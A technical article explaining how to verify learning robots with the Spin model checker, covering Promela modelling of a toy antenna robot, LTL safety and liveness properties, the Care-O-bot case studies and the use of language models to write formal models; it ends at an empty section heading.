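# Verifying learning robots with the Spin model checker, compared with simulation and physical testing

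## Learning robots and exhaustive search: the background

Model checking automatically searches all the reachable states of a model for behaviour that violates a stated property. Spin does this for models written in its own language, Promela. Learning robots are awkward to test because their controllers change with experience. The same touch on the same sensor can produce one movement early on and a different one later, so testing a new robot gives weak evidence about how it will behave after fifty collisions. A model checker can treat what the robot has learned as part of the state, along with its position and heading, and search the combinations.

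Work on Spin began at Bell Labs in 1980, according to the tool's official source repository, nimble-code's *Spin*. The tool won the ACM System Software Award in 2002 and is now open source. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) reports that people have used it on abstract sketches of distributed algorithms as well as on the detailed code that runs telephone exchanges. In robotics, the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists work with Spin on pilotless aircraft and on the communication library of a humanoid robot.

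### Reflexes and learned avoidance

In a closed-loop robot, the sensors drive the motors, and the resulting movement changes what the sensors detect next. *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving* (Chandler, 2025) describes about the simplest machine of this kind, a Braitenberg vehicle, whose sensors connect directly to its wheels. When the right-hand sensor detects an obstacle, the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left. Once the obstacle is out of the sensor's range, the wheel returns to its resting speed. If that sensor were connected to the left wheel instead, the vehicle would steer into the obstacle.

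This wiring contains no map or plan. The avoidance results from the whole loop, including the surroundings. Because the robot's own turns help determine its sensor readings, nobody can list the readings in advance and check the controller against them. Verification therefore needs a model of the environment, which specifies what the surroundings may do, as well as a model of the controller.

A reflex always comes "too late", as Porr and Wörgötter put it in *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex*, because it fires only after the painful or dangerous event that triggers it. The solution is to find another signal that reliably arrives earlier. For example, heat radiating from a hot surface reaches the hand before the pain of touching it (Porr and Wörgötter, *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*), and an animal that links the two can pull back in time.

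Their method for forming that link, input correlation learning, needs only the two signals. The controller holds a learned weight, a number that sets how strongly it reacts to the early signal. At each moment the weight changes in proportion to the early signal multiplied by the reflex signal's rate of change. Filters stretch both signals out in time, so that the signal from a brief early touch overlaps with the one from the collision. The weight goes up if the early signal comes first and down if the reflex signal does. Once the robot avoids the obstacle early enough, the reflex signal stays flat, so the product is zero and the weight stops changing.

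Porr and Wörgötter had already tried an earlier version of the rule on a physical robot with three collision sensors and two range finders, in an arena with three obstacles. The robot's built-in reflex was to back off and turn after a hit. It collided often early in a trial, but not after learning. It always reached a stable solution, though Porr and Wörgötter stress that the solutions were not unique and attribute this partly to different starting conditions. Usually the robot kept driving and steered around obstacles, but sometimes it stopped in front of one or rocked slightly back and forth. The same controller and learning rule can therefore produce several different behaviours depending on what happens to the robot, and anyone vouching for the controller has to account for all of them.

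### The example robot

The numerical examples use a small invented robot. It moves on a 100 by 100 grid and can face 36 directions, ten degrees apart. Long antennas on the left and right detect obstacles early, and a short inner sensor detects hits. Each hit makes the robot turn away and adds 1 to the learned weight of whichever long antenna touched something just before the hit, up to a maximum of 10. Once an antenna's weight is 5 or more, a touch on that antenna alone makes the robot turn away.

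Suppose both weights start at 0. The left antenna brushes a box, the robot drives on, the inner sensor detects a collision, and the robot turns away and its left weight rises to 1. Four more such collisions raise the weight to 5. At the sixth encounter, the robot turns as soon as its left antenna touches the box. But its right weight is still 0, so it will drive into the same box if it approaches from the other side.

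These rules are much cruder than input correlation learning. The weights move in whole steps and never fall, and a threshold replaces the graded response. Some crudeness is unavoidable because Spin can search only finitely many states, while a physical robot's position and heading vary continuously. Chandler describes the resulting compromise as a representation fine enough to decide whether the property holds and coarse enough to search in acceptable time. Even this toy example has about 43.6 million combinations of position, heading and weights. Kirwan (2014), in *Applying model checking to agent-based learning systems*, modelled a robot that does use input correlation learning. Current robots often use far larger learned controllers built from deep neural networks, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes as a challenge to traditional formal analysis.

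### A few lines of Promela

A Promela model consists of processes that run concurrently, and variables and message channels that they may share. Each process is a sequence of statements. The state of the model is the value of every variable, the contents of every channel and the point each process has reached. At any moment, each statement is either executable or blocked. An assignment is always executable, but a condition such as `wL >= 5` is executable only while it is true. A process that reaches a false condition waits there.

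Here is the left half of the example robot, without the grid:

```promela
bool touchL, hit;      /* left antenna touching; inner sensor hit */
byte wL = 0;           /* learned weight, left antenna: 0 to 10 */

active proctype robot()
{
  do
  :: touchL = false                 /* clear ground: drive on */
  :: touchL = true;                 /* the left antenna touches */
     if
     :: wL >= 5 -> turn_right()     /* learned: turn away now */
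     :: else -> skip                /* not yet: drive on */
     fi;
     if
     :: skip                        /* the obstacle slides past */
     :: hit = true; turn_right();   /* the inner sensor reports a hit */
        if
        :: wL < 10 -> wL++
        :: else -> skip
        fi;
        hit = false
     fi
  od
}
```

`proctype` introduces a kind of process, and `active` starts one. `turn_right()` is shorthand for a line, defined elsewhere, that changes the heading. A `do` block repeats forever, and an `if` block runs once. In both, a double colon marks the start of each option, and the process may take any option whose first statement is executable. In the `if` that tests the weight, exactly one option is available at a time. At the top of the loop, two options are always available, clear ground or a touch, and the model doesn't specify which one the process takes. This is called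 nondeterminism, where the model allows several next steps and Spin must examine them all.

Nondeterminism represents everything the modeller cannot predict. Promela has no statement for reading input because, as Holzmann explains in *Using SPIN*, a model must be complete before it can be verified, and input would come from outside the model. The model must therefore include everything the robot may encounter. For simplicity, the fragment above allows a touch or a hit at any time. A fuller model would calculate these events from the robot's position on the grid and the positions of the obstacles.

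A model with several processes has a further source of nondeterminism, since any process that can take a step may be the next to take one. Promela makes no assumption about their relative speeds. Chandler gives an example with a shared variable that starts at 1. Process A waits for the variable to equal 1 and then adds 1 to it; process B waits for the same condition and then subtracts 1. Those four statements allow six different runs. In four of them, both processes pass their check before either changes the variable, and it ends at 1 again. In the other two, one process finishes before the other has checked the variable, and the other waits forever. A reader could easily miss this, even though the model is only about eight lines long. If a robot shares its floor with a moving obstacle and each has its own process, the same choice of which goes next arises at every move.

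### One run or all of them

Spin can execute a model in two ways. In simulation mode, it resolves each open choice with a random number, producing one possible run. In verification mode, it generates a C program for the model, and that program explores every choice.

The search is depth-first. It starts from the initial state, takes one of the available steps, stores the new state and continues from it. When it reaches a state it has already stored, or one with no steps left to try, it backs up to the most recent state with an untried step and takes that step. It ends when no untried steps remain. Since every Promela variable has a finite range and every channel a fixed capacity, the number of states is finite, so the search will end if it has enough memory and time.

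The store of visited states makes this practical. Each pass round the loop in the fragment has three possible outcomes (clear ground, a touch without a hit, a touch with a hit), so twenty passes have about 3.5 billion possible histories. But many of those histories lead to the same heading and the same weight, and so have the same future, which Spin explores only once. The fragment has at most a few thousand distinct states, and a search that visits them all covers all 3.5 billion histories and every longer one.

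Simulation can miss a rare fault that exhaustive search would find. For example, a fault might appear only if the robot's first ten passes all end in a hit. With an even chance at each choice, a pass ends in a hit one time in four, so a random run would find the fault about once in a million attempts. Exhaustive search would find it however unlikely it is, because it checks every reachable state. Running the robot's actual program in a simulated room has the same limitation as Spin's random mode, however realistic the physics, because each run follows one path from one starting point. Holzmann writes that simulations are for debugging a model and "cannot prove anything about it".

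### Properties and counterexamples

Spin needs a definition of a violation before it can search for one. The simplest kind is an assertion, a condition placed at some point in the model's text that must be true whenever a process reaches that point. Properties of whole runs are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to ordinary true-or-false conditions. "Always p" means that p holds in every state of the run, "eventually p" means that p holds now or in some later state, and "p until q" means that p holds at least until q does. A stronger form of "until" also requires that q eventually holds. The operators can be combined, so "always eventually p" means that at every point in the run, p holds then or later. A model satisfies a formula only if all its runs do.

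Recent versions of Spin accept such formulas in the model file itself, in the style of Debian's *ltl_always_eventually.pml*, a nine-line sample packaged with version 6.5.2. Two for the example robot might be:

```promela
ltl bounded { always (wL <= 10) }
ltl settles { eventually always (!hit) }
```

The formula `bounded` is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A finite run can refute it, because once the weight reaches 11 the property is violated whatever happens next. The formula `settles` says that from some moment on there are no more hits. This is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the hits may still stop later, however many there have been. Both kinds of property are needed. When Porr and Wörgötter's robot comes to rest in front of an obstacle, it satisfies any safety property about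 collisions while it stands there, but it makes no progress.

Checking a liveness property means looking for an endless run that violates it. Because the model has finitely many states, an endless run must revisit some of them, so if there is a violation, there is one that consists of a path leading into a loop. Spin first negates the property, here to "hits go on recurring for ever", and turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that accepts an endless run if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. The verifier steps the automaton and the model together. One depth-first search finds the marked states that are reachable from the start, and a second, nested inside it, tests whether each can get back to itself. According to Holzmann, this takes roughly twice as long as a safety check and hardly any extra memory. The method may not list every such loop, but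 it is certain to find one if any exist.

A run that breaks the property is a counterexample. It is a finite path to the bad state for a safety property, and a path followed by a loop for a liveness property. Spin writes the counterexample to a trail file, which is only a list of number triples, according to *Modelling with Promela*, RTEMS's guide for developers who use Spin to generate tests for the operating system. The user then replays the trail in simulation mode to see what happened, statement by statement.

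In the fragment above, `bounded` holds and `settles` fails. The form of the counterexample can be worked out by hand. A loop must return to exactly the same state, including the learned weight, but a hit below weight 10 raises the weight and nothing ever lowers it. Any loop that contains a hit must therefore stay at weight 10. In one such run, the robot collides ten times and reaches weight 10. From then on it turns away at each touch but is still hit, until its heading returns to an earlier value and the loop closes. This failure has little to do with the learning rule. The fragment lets a hit follow any touch, whichever way the robot has turned, so it allows sequences of hits that no arrangement of boxes on a floor could produce. If the grid and the obstacles were added to the model, the same formula might hold or might fail, and a failure would be more interesting.

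### The model and the machine

Spin searches a model of the robot rather than the robot itself. The modeller leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to the property and adds things that the robot's own program doesn't contain, especially assumptions about the surroundings. Holzmann recommends worst-case assumptions. If Spin finishes an exhaustive search of the example robot's model without finding an error, no run of the model breaks the property. The physical robot can still break it only if it can do something that the model cannot.

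A real robot can usually do things that its model cannot. Chandler describes sensor failures and actuation errors as ordinary in real robots, and raises them as an objection to simulators, which also idealise the world. For example, an antenna that has worn loose might miss one touch in a hundred. If the model's antennae always report a touch, Spin examines no runs in which a touch is missed, and its result does not apply to them. The modeller can include the defect by adding an option for a touch to go unreported. Spin will then search every pattern of missed touches, including the one in which the antenna never works again.

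## Writing the Promela model and what the work costs

Adding an option for a missed touch takes one line of Promela, but its effect depends on earlier modelling choices, such as how often the model reads the antennas. If it reads them every 10 cm, a missed touch means the robot senses nothing for 10 cm, whereas if it reads them once per encounter with a box, the robot misses the whole box. It makes sense to choose the time step first, then the rounding of position and heading, then the learning rule, and finally the surroundings, because each choice limits the later ones.

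### The time step

Promela has no clock. A run is a sequence of states, and the modeller decides how much time or travel separates one state from the next. The earlier fragment counted encounters, which takes little computation but doesn't measure distance. With a grid, a fixed step is more natural. Each cell of the example robot's floor is 2 cm wide, which makes the floor 2 m square, and the robot drives 10 cm, or five cells, per step. In each step the model moves the robot, reads the sensors, updates the weights and sets the next heading. Putting these actions inside an `atomic` block stops Spin from storing the intermediate states.

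A moving obstacle, such as a slow trolley, needs more care to model. If the trolley has its own process, Spin will examine runs in which it crosses the whole floor between two steps of the robot. Using a variable to make the processes take turns rules out these runs, as does moving the robot and the trolley in a single process.

Real robots' rules often include time conditions. The Care-O-bot, a home-assistant robot at the University of Hertfordshire, has a rule that applies only when one of its goals has been false for 60 minutes. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues coded that hour as five values 15 minutes apart and dropped most delays of a minute or less. They noted that finer values would enlarge the model. In *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, Gainer built a translator for the same robot's rules that lets the user set the number of seconds per state. By default,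 it ignores any time condition shorter than half the time a state represents, so a coarse setting can change what a rule means without the user noticing.

### Rounding position and heading

Promela uses only whole numbers. When the robot faces 10 degrees, a five-cell step should take it 4.92 cells across and 0.87 up, but a model that rounds to the nearest cell moves it 5 across and 1 up. Each step starts from the last rounded position, so the error grows. After 20 steps, the modelled robot is 20 cells up instead of 17.4, an error of more than 5 cm. Rounding also gives some different headings the same move. If halves round up, 30 and 40 degrees both move the robot four cells across and three up.

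One repair is to assume only that the robot is somewhere in its cell, and to let a step end in any cell the robot could reach from some point in the old one. A 2 cm square cell, shifted by the exact distance, overlaps at most four cells of the grid, so each move has up to four outcomes and Spin tries them all. The true position then always lies inside the modelled cell, at most 1.41 cm from its centre, however long the run. This is a form of abstraction, and a later section covers what such a model can prove. The heading needs the same treatment, because real motors do not turn in exact tens of degrees. A heading error of 5 degrees shifts the end of a 10 cm step by almost 0.9 cm, and the modeller has to allow for this when working out which cells the robot can reach.

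### The post between two steps

Checking for contact only at the end of each step can cause worse errors than rounding. Suppose the robot, treated as a point, drives along a straight line and the model checks for contact at 0 cm, 10 cm, 20 cm and so on. A post 4 cm thick stands between 13 cm and 17 cm. The robot is clear of the post at both 10 cm and 20 cm, so the model records no contact even though the robot has driven through it. If the post stands at a random distance along the line, the check detects the collision only four times in ten. Spin can search this model completely and still report that the robot never hits the post. The learned weight doesn't rise either, since it rises only after a recorded hit.

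One way to repair this is to check the swept path, meaning the whole line between the start *p* and the end *q* of the step. Let *c* be the centre of the post, *r* its radius (2 cm) and *e* the largest position error (1.41 cm). The point on the path nearest to the post, and its distance *d* from the centre, are:

- t = ((c − p) · (q − p)) / |q − p|², limited to the range 0 to 1
- d = |p + t(q − p) − c|

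With exact positions, the robot touches the post if *d* is at most *r*. In the example, the nearest point is halfway along the step, *d* is 0, and the model records the contact. With rounded positions, *p* and *q* may each be wrong by up to *e*, so every point between them is also wrong by at most *e*. The test has to be *d* ≤ *r* + *e* to catch every real contact, where *r* + *e* is 3.41 cm.

The other repair keeps the check at the end of each step and enlarges the post. No point on a 10 cm path is more than 5 cm from the nearer end, so if the true path touches the post, which has a radius of 2 cm, one end of the path lies within 7 cm of the post's centre. Rounding can shift the modelled position of that end by up to 1.41 cm, so giving the modelled post a radius of 8.41 cm catches every contact. The arithmetic is simpler, but the 4 cm post becomes almost 17 cm wide, and a robot that passes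 8 cm from the post's centre can register a touch.

Those extra touches do no harm if the property is that the robot never touches the post, since a pass still holds for the real robot. They matter a good deal for a robot that learns. A contact turns the robot and can raise its weight. If the model forces a contact where the real robot would have slipped past, the run in which it drives on with its old weight disappears from the search. The margin should therefore be a choice. For the swept path, with `d2` as the square of *d* in square millimetres:

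```promela
if
:: d2 <= 35*35 -> contact = true     /* may have touched */
:: d2 >  5*5   -> contact = false    /* may have missed  */
fi
```

The robot has certainly touched the post below 5 mm and missed it above 35 mm. Between those values either outcome is possible, and Spin explores both. The model needs a similar choice within the enlarged post's margin.

### The learning rule

A hit raises an antenna's weight only if that antenna touched something just before, so the model has to remember recent touches. Here is the left half, where `sinceL` counts the steps since the left antenna last touched something and stops at 2:

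```promela
inline learn()
{
  if
  :: touchL -> sinceL = 0
  :: !touchL && sinceL < 2 -> sinceL++
  :: else -> skip
  fi;
  if
  :: hit && sinceL < 2 && wL < 10 -> wL++
  :: else -> skip
  fi
}
```

Two such counters with three values each multiply the 43.6 million combinations of position, heading and weights by nine, to about 392 million. If each time step covers only 2 cm, the same memory of the last 20 cm needs eleven values per antenna, and the total passes 5 billion. Gainer's translator adds the same kind of counter automatically, for example when a rule depends on whether the doorbell rang in the last ten seconds.

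A graded learning rule requires more states. Storing each weight in hundredths gives 1,001 values where the example has 11, which multiplies the number of possible weight combinations by 8,281. Even hundredths may be too coarse. If a hit should add 0.004 and the model rounds to the nearest hundredth, every addition rounds to zero and the modelled robot never learns. Input correlation learning also depends on filtered signals that persist from one moment to the next, so the state must include their current values too, which complicates any detailed model of the Glasgow robot.

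### What the surroundings may do

The simplest freedom to give the surroundings is the starting position. A short loop lets Spin choose any value in a range, because at each pass it may either count up or stop:

```promela
inline any(v, max) { v = 0; do :: v < max -> v++ :: break od }
```

Choosing the two coordinates and the heading this way gives 360,000 possible starts. Boxes at fixed places can be written as constants, which add nothing to the state, but the result then holds only for that arrangement. Letting Spin place a single box in any of the 10,000 cells covers every position, but it can multiply the number of states by 10,000 because the model must store the box's position.

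Options can also stand for faults other than missed touches. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) uses Promela's open choices both for the order in which processes run and for the failures its model injects. A robot model can treat a slipping wheel the same way. It is difficult to decide how much freedom to give the surroundings, because too little hides faults and too much produces failures that no floor could cause, as when the earlier fragment allowed a hit after any touch.

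### Running the robot's own C code

Many robots already have a controller written in C, and recoding it in Promela invites mistakes. Since version 4.0, Spin has accepted C inside a model. `c_decl` declares C data and functions, `c_code` runs a piece of C as a single step, and `c_expr` evaluates a C expression as a condition. Spin passes all this to the compiler without interpreting it. It therefore knows about a variable inside the C code only if the modeller names it in a `c_track` statement, which gives the variable's address and size:

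```promela
c_decl {
  extern float wL, wR;      /* learned weights */
  extern long  odometer;    /* distance driven, for the log */
  extern void  control(int touch, int hit);
};
c_track "&wL" "sizeof(float)" "Matched";
c_track "&wR" "sizeof(float)" "Matched";
c_track "&odometer" "sizeof(long)" "UnMatched";
```

In *Model-Driven Software Verification*, Holzmann and Joshi distinguish two uses of this information. The depth-first search needs it to restore each variable's earlier value when it backs up, and to check whether a state it reaches matches one it has already stored. Spin restores every variable that has a `c_track` statement, but it compares only those marked `Matched`, which is the default. The odometer should be left out of the comparison. It grows at every step, so if Spin compared it, no state would ever count as visited before. Leaving it out is safe because nothing the robot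 does depends on it.

If a learned weight is `UnMatched`, however, Spin can miss an error in the model. Suppose the search first brings the robot to a certain cell, facing east, with a left weight `wL` of 4. The left antenna touches a box, the robot drives on, and Spin explores everything that follows. Later, another path leads to the same cell and heading with `wL` at 5, which would make the robot turn right at the touch, towards a stairwell. Because Spin ignores `wL` when comparing states, it treats the two as the same, backs up and never examines the turn.

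Holzmann and Joshi give a smaller example that can be checked by hand. Two variables start at 0 and both go up by 1 at each step, but *x* returns to 0 after 2 and *y* after 3. The property to check is that their sum is always even. The modeller tells Spin to compare states only by whether the sum is odd or even. After one step the sum is 2, which is even, as at the start, so Spin treats this as a state it has already visited, stops, and reports that the property holds. The report is wrong, because at the third step *x* is 0, *y* is 3 and the sum is odd.

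Forgetting the `c_track` statement causes a different problem, because Spin then doesn't restore the variable either. When the search backs up to an earlier position, the weight keeps its value from the branch the search has just left, and the robot continues from a state it may never have been in. According to Holzmann, Joshi and Groce, in *Model Driven Code Checking*, the verifier can then produce counterexamples that fail on replay with the message "transition unexecutable". The message is a useful warning, but it can appear only if the search finds a counterexample to replay.

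Comparing decimal weights exactly is also awkward, since 4.999999 and 5.000001 count as different states. Spin can instead compare simplified copies of values while still restoring the exact ones. Holzmann and Joshi did this for noughts and crosses, using a number that is the same for all rotations and reflections of a board. This cut the search from 5,510 states to 771, close to the minimum of 765. The method is safe there because rotated or reflected boards have matching futures. Rounding weights is not guaranteed to be safe. For example, 4.99 and 5.01 both round to 5, but only 5.01 would make a robot with a threshold of 5 turn.

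Holzmann and colleagues used embedded C on about ten thousand lines of mission-critical spacecraft code, including file-storage modules for NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. They had written the storage code themselves and kept its key data in one block of memory, so a few `c_track` statements could cover it. A robot controller that someone else wrote, with filter histories and counters scattered through it, will take longer to prepare.

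### The Care-O-bot studies

The Care-O-bot is the best-documented case of a working robot modelled for Spin. It doesn't learn, and its high-level decisions come from 31 fixed rules in a database, each with a condition and a list of actions. For example, one rule lowers the tray if it is raised and empty, and turns the robot's light yellow while the tray moves.

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) rewrote the robot's rules as plain if-then statements and turned these into Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. An existing program, BrahmsToPromela, then translated the Brahms model into Promela. Most rules each became a single Brahms rule, but those that ask the user a question needed more than one. Brahms suited the task because its rules closely resemble the robot's own and because the translator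 already existed. The team also had to use Brahms to model the house, a clock and a person who could do one of five things or nothing.

They checked four properties:

- If the robot believes the person has sent it to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the robot believes the person has sent it to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone is on the sofa with the television on, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether the person wants to watch.
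- At 5 pm the robot comes to believe that medicine is due.

All four properties held, but they are statements about beliefs, and the model assumed that every sensor was accurate. The fourth is also weaker than the original requirement that the robot should remind the person. Each check took 20 to 31 seconds and 10 to 12 gigabytes of memory. Three of the checks involved 652,573 states, and the check of the television property involved 746,497.

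In a second study, *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) focused on the weakest part of the model, the person. They also used a form of compression in Spin, which cut memory use for the basic model to about 400 megabytes, and limited the television property to one question an hour. They then refined the environment model three times, using the sensor log of someone who had lived in the house for four days and 11 hours.

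The first refinement replayed the log exactly, so the person had no choices. The full translation of the log's 569 entries failed because Spin allows at most 255 symbolic names in one list and BrahmsToPromela needed more. The team had to cut the log to its first 21 hours, about a fifth of the total. The second refinement dropped the timetable and let the person choose freely among 26 activities. But activities in the log overlapped, as when someone sits at the dining table, eats and takes medicine at the same time. The third refinement therefore treated each combination found in the log as its own activity, which gave 133.

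| Environment model | States | Memory (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: six options each hour | 302,160–576,317 | 399–410 | 9.7–18.0 |
| Logged day: no choices, 21 hours | 45,272–114,501 | 674–1,463 | 3.3–8.4 |
| 26 separate activities | 1,122,836–1,300,161 | 1,118–1,223 | 104–111 |
| 133 combined activities | 4,248,201–4,587,998 | 5,354–6,190 | 848–872 |

All four properties held in every version. The richest model took up to 90 times as long to check as the basic one for the same property, but still under 15 minutes on a laptop. The model of the logged day had the fewest states but used more memory than the basic model, presumably because each state had to store a marker for every logged event. It covers a single run, so it provides little evidence about other days. However, someone can compare it with what the real robot did in those 21 hours, a check that belongs with physical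 trials.

Dixon and colleagues give reason to doubt that the properties were robust. They translated the same rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV, and changed two things. Sensors for the doorbell, the fridge door, the television and so on could now switch on or off at any moment, and the model included the priorities by which the robot chooses between rules and interrupts one for another. The 2014 model had left out the priorities and assumed that the doorbell never rang, so only one rule could apply at a time. With the changes, they could no longer prove any of the properties from 2014. Of the seven properties they checked, three held and four failed. If the person sends the robot to the kitchen and the doorbell rings, the robot responds to the doorbell first and is not guaranteed to reach the kitchen afterwards.

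Some of this may be an artefact, since it is unrealistic for a doorbell to ring for ever or never ring at all. But some of it looks real, because the rule that announces an open fridge door also clears the robot's goal of going to the sofa. One alert at the wrong moment can therefore cancel the person's order. Giving the person 133 activities made them more lifelike but did not address how the rules compete. The hand-written model was also smaller, with 130,593 reachable states and checks that took 6 to 12 seconds, because it had none of the machinery that came with Brahms.

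There is less evidence about human effort. Both papers by Webster and colleagues report machine times to a tenth of a second but give no working hours. Dixon and colleagues describe translation by hand as time-consuming and prone to error, which is about the most precise account available.

### Building models automatically

The hand translation was hard to keep up to date because the Hertfordshire team kept adding and removing rules. Gainer wrote a translation program, CRutoN, as an undergraduate dissertation, which gives a rough idea of the work involved, and later published it with Dixon and colleagues in *CRutoN*. The program reads the rules into an intermediate form and converts that to NuSMV input. On the rules that Dixon and colleagues had translated by hand, it needed the user's help once, for a behaviour with no conditions, and its model gave the same results as the hand-translated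 one on all seven properties. Gainer had hoped to produce Promela as well but ran out of time.

When a rule uses a new form of wording, someone has to add a short grammar entry to the tool. Gainer did this for every new form in a second set of rules, in much less time than writing the model by hand would have taken. The tool is also built on the assumption that the behaviours the robot picks between at random have no conditions of their own, and the model would be inaccurate if they did. Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues automated a similar step at a lower level, translating a robot's functional layer from the engineering framework GenoM into the formal language Fiacre. Their translation includes the behaviour of the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs.

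Translation requires readable rules or code. When a component is closed or badly documented, researchers can experiment on it instead. Khalili, Narizzano and colleagues (2016) did this for YARP, the middleware of the humanoid robot iCub, in *Learning Middleware Models for Verification of Distributed Control Programs*. Their program sends a component sequences of inputs, records the outputs and builds a small state machine intended to behave the same way. It then tests the machine with up to 200 random sequences. If the machine's output differs from the component's, the program extends the machine and tries again. The team translated the finished machine into Promela, translated the robot's application code by hand, and gave both to Spin.

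The approach found real problems. For example, one kind of YARP connection keeps only the newest message by default, so a program that waits for two messages can lose the first and wait forever, while the sender waits for a reply. Spin can find this deadlock using the inferred model.

Inferring a basic connection with four states took 10 minutes. A buffer for seven messages, with 16 states, took almost ten hours, nearly all of it spent on overhead such as waiting for replies and resetting the system. The random tests can't prove that the inferred model is correct, so it may lack a rare behaviour, which Spin would then never examine. The method also doesn't extend easily to the robot's movements. A physical robot has millions of combinations of position and weight, too many to infer at this speed, and somebody would have to return it to its starting point and reset its weights to zero before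 each experiment.

### Models written by language models

Large language models now offer a third route. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 studies and finds that language models generally do well at syntax but struggle to get the meaning right. It describes automating model checking itself as largely unexplored. This literature seems to contain no error rates for Promela. The available figures are for other languages, mostly TLA+, which engineers use to specify concurrent and distributed systems and which has its own model checker.

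Those figures vary enormously. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, and at best 26.6 percent of the specifications parsed and 8.6 percent passed the model checker. A month later, *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reported 97 to 100 percent fidelity in TLA+ for every Claude model it tested, though its score excludes some kinds of failure. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but an error rate means little unless the model and the task are named.

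The modeling language also matters. In *SysMoBench* (2025), four leading language models of that year wrote specifications of a simple lock in two less common languages, Alloy and PAT. Every PAT specification failed the syntax check, often because it contained phrases from C or Promela. *PAT-Agent* (2025) found that even the strongest single language model wrote PAT code that failed to compile in 25 percent of cases. Language models are probably more familiar with Promela than with PAT, but how much more is a guess.

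Syntax errors are easy to notice, but *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) describes subtler errors in TLA+ models of Python programs, including a function call that the language model left out. If a Promela model of a robot omitted the call that updates the weights, it would still compile, and Spin might find nothing wrong even though the modelled robot never learns. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* raises the concern that a language model may be reciting the published paper behind a system instead of describing the system it was given. For a one-off laboratory robot, there may be no accurate published description to recite.

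*PAT-Agent* feeds counterexamples back to the language model, which revises the formal model until every requirement holds. This suits a new design, where the requirements define what the model should do, but it is risky for a robot that already exists. If the real robot can get stuck in a corner, a correct model will fail the requirement that it never gets stuck, and repeated revision will remove that behaviour from the model even though the robot still has it.

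### Proofs about code and models of the floor

Proving things about code itself now takes much less labour. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years; the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. The same approach could be used on a robot's control code, for instance to prove that the learning function never raises a weight above 10, whatever sequence of touches and hits it receives.

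That property holds for any sequence of touches because the limit is in the code, but the property that the robot eventually stops hitting boxes is false for a sequence with a hit at every step for ever. To prove anything useful, the modeller has to specify which touches can follow which turns. That depends on where the boxes stand, how far the antennas reach and how much the wheels slip, none of which is in the control code. Holzmann and colleagues divide the work the same way, running the application's C code unchanged and using Promela only to model its environment. For the example robot, easier proofs would take care of `learn()`, but someone would still have to measure the antennas and decide how close to a 4 cm post counts as a touch.

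## Stating the properties and knowing which ones Spin can prove

Once the model defines what counts as a hit, the modeller has to state how the robot should behave. The example robot should learn from its collisions and then stop having them. A robot that starts with both weights at 0 has to hit things to learn, so the formula must allow the hits that train it and forbid any later ones. The formula `always (!hit)` is too strong because it forbids every hit.

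Call the robot trained when both weights are at least 5. The timing needs some care. When a hit raises the last weight from 4 to 5, `hit` is still true, so for a moment the robot is both trained and in collision. A formula that forbids hits after training would fail on the very hit that completed the training. To avoid this, the model clears the old sensor readings at the start of each step and only then updates a `trained` flag:

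```promela
hit = false; touchL = false; touchR = false;
trained = (wL >= 5 && wR >= 5);
```

### From requirements to formulas

```promela
ltl clean   { always (trained implies always (!hit)) }
ltl settles { eventually always (!hit) }
ltl prompt  { always (pending <= 3) }
```

`clean` means that once the robot is trained, it never hits a box again. It is a safety property, because a finite run in which the robot finishes training and later hits a box violates it. The same form appears in *patterns.pml*, a file of stock formulas in Debian's Spin package. The second `always` makes no difference for the example robot, which stays trained because its weights never fall. With input correlation learning, a weight can drop back below the threshold, and without the second `always` the formula would allow hits while the robot was no longer trained.

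`settles`, from the first section, is the liveness property that hits eventually stop. Neither formula implies the other. A robot that hits six boxes after training and none after that satisfies `settles` but violates `clean`. If a robot never finishes training and keeps colliding forever, it satisfies `clean` but violates `settles`.

`prompt` means that after a hit the robot turns away within three steps. Suppose `clear` is true when the line the robot is about to drive touches no obstacle. The formula `always (hit implies eventually clear)` would be a liveness property, and it would allow the robot to push against a box for a million steps first. Setting a limit turns it into a safety property, but LTL is poor at counting. Spin normally leaves out the "next" operator because, as Spin's *LTL* manual page explains, it can invalidate one of the shortcuts in the search. In any case "next" would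 count Promela statements rather than robot steps. Even "at most twice" takes a deeply nested formula in Debian's pattern file, where a comment records that Spin runs out of memory on some variants. A counter in the model is easier:

```promela
byte pending = 0;    /* steps since a hit with the way still blocked */

inline watch()       /* runs last in each step */
{
  if
  :: clear -> pending = 0
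  :: !clear && (hit || pending > 0) && pending <= 3 -> pending++
  :: else -> skip
  fi
}
```

The step with the hit counts as 1, so `pending` reaches 4 only if the way is still blocked three steps later. The counter has five possible values, which could raise the 392 million combinations from the previous section to almost 2 billion, though many of those will be unreachable. The modeller could also write `assert(pending <= 3)` at the end of `watch()`. According to the official roadmap for Spin users, assertions should be enough in most practical cases.

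All these formulas can go in one file, and the option `-N clean` selects the one named `clean` for checking. Since version 6.0.0, released in December 2010, the user writes the property that should hold and Spin negates it, according to Debian's *V6.Updates*. In older examples that use `spin -f`, the formula describes the error, so copying it into a modern model reverses its meaning. Liveness properties also need the option `-a`. Without it, the verifier doesn't look for endless runs and can report no errors for `settles` even when `settles` is false. The roadmap advises anyone in doubt to assume that the property is a liveness property.

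### Properties of the learning itself

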